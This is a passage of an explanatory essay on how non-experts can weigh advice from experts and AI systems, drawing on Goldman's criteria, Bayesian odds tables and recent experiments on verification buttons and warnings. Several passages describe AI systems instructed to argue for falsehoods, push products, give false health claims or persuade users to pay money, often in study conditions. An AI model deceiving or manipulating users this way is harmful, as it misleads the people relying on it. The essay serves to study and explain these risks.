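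This does not contradict the classroom results. The fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a page and picked out sources they had reason to trust. Aslett's participants searched to evaluate a story, with no training in how to choose among the results, much like the historian who found only the lobbyists' own pages. Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their ratings of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Plenty of reliable material about the pandemic was available by then, but this was also true during Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment, so the amount of reliable coverage cannot fully explain the difference.

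### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have studied a more abstract version of the problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, when she has no opinions in their field that she would rely on. He compares her to a juror who has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar evidence about experts and finds five kinds:

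1. the arguments that the experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which she cannot check. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. They are nearly useless for judging an AI adviser, because a language model replies quickly and fluently whichever side it defends. Unanswered objections remain informative when two equally capable systems argue against each other, which is one possible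 explanation for the gains from debate.

Agreement is worth something only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Their agreement multiplies the novice's odds on H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

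If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. If X is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, his opinion alone moves a novice from even odds to 4 to 1 in favor of his answer.

| Second adviser | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, also right 80 percent of the time | 16 to 1 | 94% |
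| Agrees with X 90 percent of the time when X is right, 60 percent when X is wrong | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| A copy of X | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Asking the same AI model the same question in a second window is close to consulting a copy. Models from different developers are less alike, but they learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. Search results that repeat one another, as in a data void, are not independent sources either. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not hold in general. For example, a follower might have chosen his guru for good reasons, which would make his choice some evidence, but a second window rarely adds evidence in this way.

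Credentials show that qualified people have judged someone competent. The closest equivalent for an AI system is its test results, some of which are impressive. But a benchmark does not show whether the company running a particular chatbot has instructed it to argue for something false. A doctor's licence does not guarantee honesty either, but a doctor can lose it by lying to a patient.

Goldman considers a source's interests one of the easier things for a novice to learn about. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system's equivalent of an interest is its instructions, which users usually cannot see. The same model may give balanced answers on one website and promote a product on another. Users can often find out who runs the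 website, so lateral reading applies better to a chatbot's operator than to the chatbot.

Goldman puts the most hope in track records, but he has to explain how novices could use them when they cannot check an expert's answers. He argues that anyone can later check some statements that only experts could assess at first. In 2000, few people could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a novice can see whether a car starts again after a repair. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must have knowledge that the novice lacks, and can then vouch for other experts.

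An AI system can build up a far longer record than any human expert, because it answers the same kinds of question for millions of people. The record helps only if someone reports whether the answers were right, since people in the puzzle experiments adjusted their trust only with feedback. The adviser also has to stay the same, and an operator can change the model or its instructions overnight. Users can check answers about recipes and tax forms, but a good record on those may be weak evidence about the system's advice on welds, which users can't check.

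### Refusing to follow the argument

If a reader can assess neither an argument nor its author, she might do best to ignore the argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", borrowing the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failures to control a situation. He recalls being convinced by unorthodox theories of ancient history, then just as convinced by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that his feeling of conviction was no guide to the truth in that field. The philosopher Michael Huemer has defended a related policy, that laypeople should adopt the view of most experts instead of weighing the arguments themselves. A layperson gains little by reaching the experts' conclusion on her own, and if she reaches a different one, she is more likely than they are to be wrong.

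Suppose the experts are right 90 percent of the time when someone gives the lawyer an argument against them. If she accepts 80 percent of these arguments, roughly as the less confident people in the puzzle conversations did, she ends up right 26 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If she accepts none of them, she is right 90 percent of the time.

But she also stays wrong on the other 10 percent, however good the arguments are, so the policy is only as good as her starting beliefs. Someone who leans towards a conspiracy theory and refuses to listen would also resist AI systems that argue for the truth, like some of those in Costello and colleagues' experiments. Huemer's version avoids much of this problem because it starts from expert opinion. It still depends on specialists who follow unfamiliar arguments, since otherwise the experts could never correct themselves.

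A less drastic policy, when she cannot assess an argument, is to investigate before changing her mind. If the argument is any good, experts should have responded to it, and she can look for their response. This also protects her from an adviser who falsely claims that experts agree with him. She cannot check the chemistry, but she can usually find out what metallurgists think if she looks outside the conversation.

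### A button for checking

Developers could make such checks easier. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each asked one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational, even when its claims were absurd.

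The researchers also varied the warnings and checks users were given. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked. When checking was optional, nearly half the participants did it.

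People who choose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so the optional button cannot show how much checking contributed. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry gives no separate results for it. Because every answer was false, the experiment also cannot show whether checking would have restored trust in true answers. Users of a built-in button must also trust the operator, who could dishonestly leave it out or have it approve everything. The operator has much less control over what users find in a new tab.

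### What a warning changes

Reading a warning takes less effort than checking, and it can reduce persuasion considerably. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, preprint) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued with people about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued with them about one of 15 political questions in the other. The model almost always argued against the participant's view. Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate, and that someone may have prompted them to persuade or to present one side.

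Without a warning, opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction. Warnings cut this movement by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7).

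This does not show that warned people judged better. The questions were political, with reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was no correct answer to move towards. Orchinik and Rand leave it to future research whether a warning can make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

The difference matters a lot. The table starts from how often the adviser won disagreements in the first conversations of the puzzle experiments. It shows three ways a warning might affect those figures, and how often the person would then be right, depending on how often the adviser is right.

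| Effect of the warning | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Person's accuracy, adviser right 1 time in 10 | Adviser right 5 times in 10 | Adviser right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 60% | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| Halves all persuasion | 41% | 30% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Raises the threshold, same d′ | 55% | 30% | 69% | 63% | 57% |
| Halves only false persuasion | 82% | 30% | 71% | 76% | 81% |

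A warning that makes people harder to persuade of anything helps when the adviser is usually wrong and hurts when the adviser is usually right. If it halves all persuasion, it helps only when the adviser is wrong in more than about 58 percent of disagreements. Only a warning that doesn't make true arguments less persuasive helps in every column. The table relies on the untested assumption that an effect on political attitudes would carry over to factual questions. An experiment could test this by randomising both the warning and whether the adviser argues for the true answer.

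More elaborate training leaves the same question open. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 people either watch a video about the history of AI or play the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word and learning which answers earn rewards. An AI agent then asked each person for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without stating a purpose, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower after the role play than after the video (interval 4 to 65 percent).

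Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which looks more like a higher threshold for being persuaded than better judgment. Among people who paid, those who had played the role gave more to the charity on average ($72, compared with $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43, compared with $61). This might be a sign of discernment, but the comparison includes only people whom the agents persuaded, and the training affected who was in that small group.
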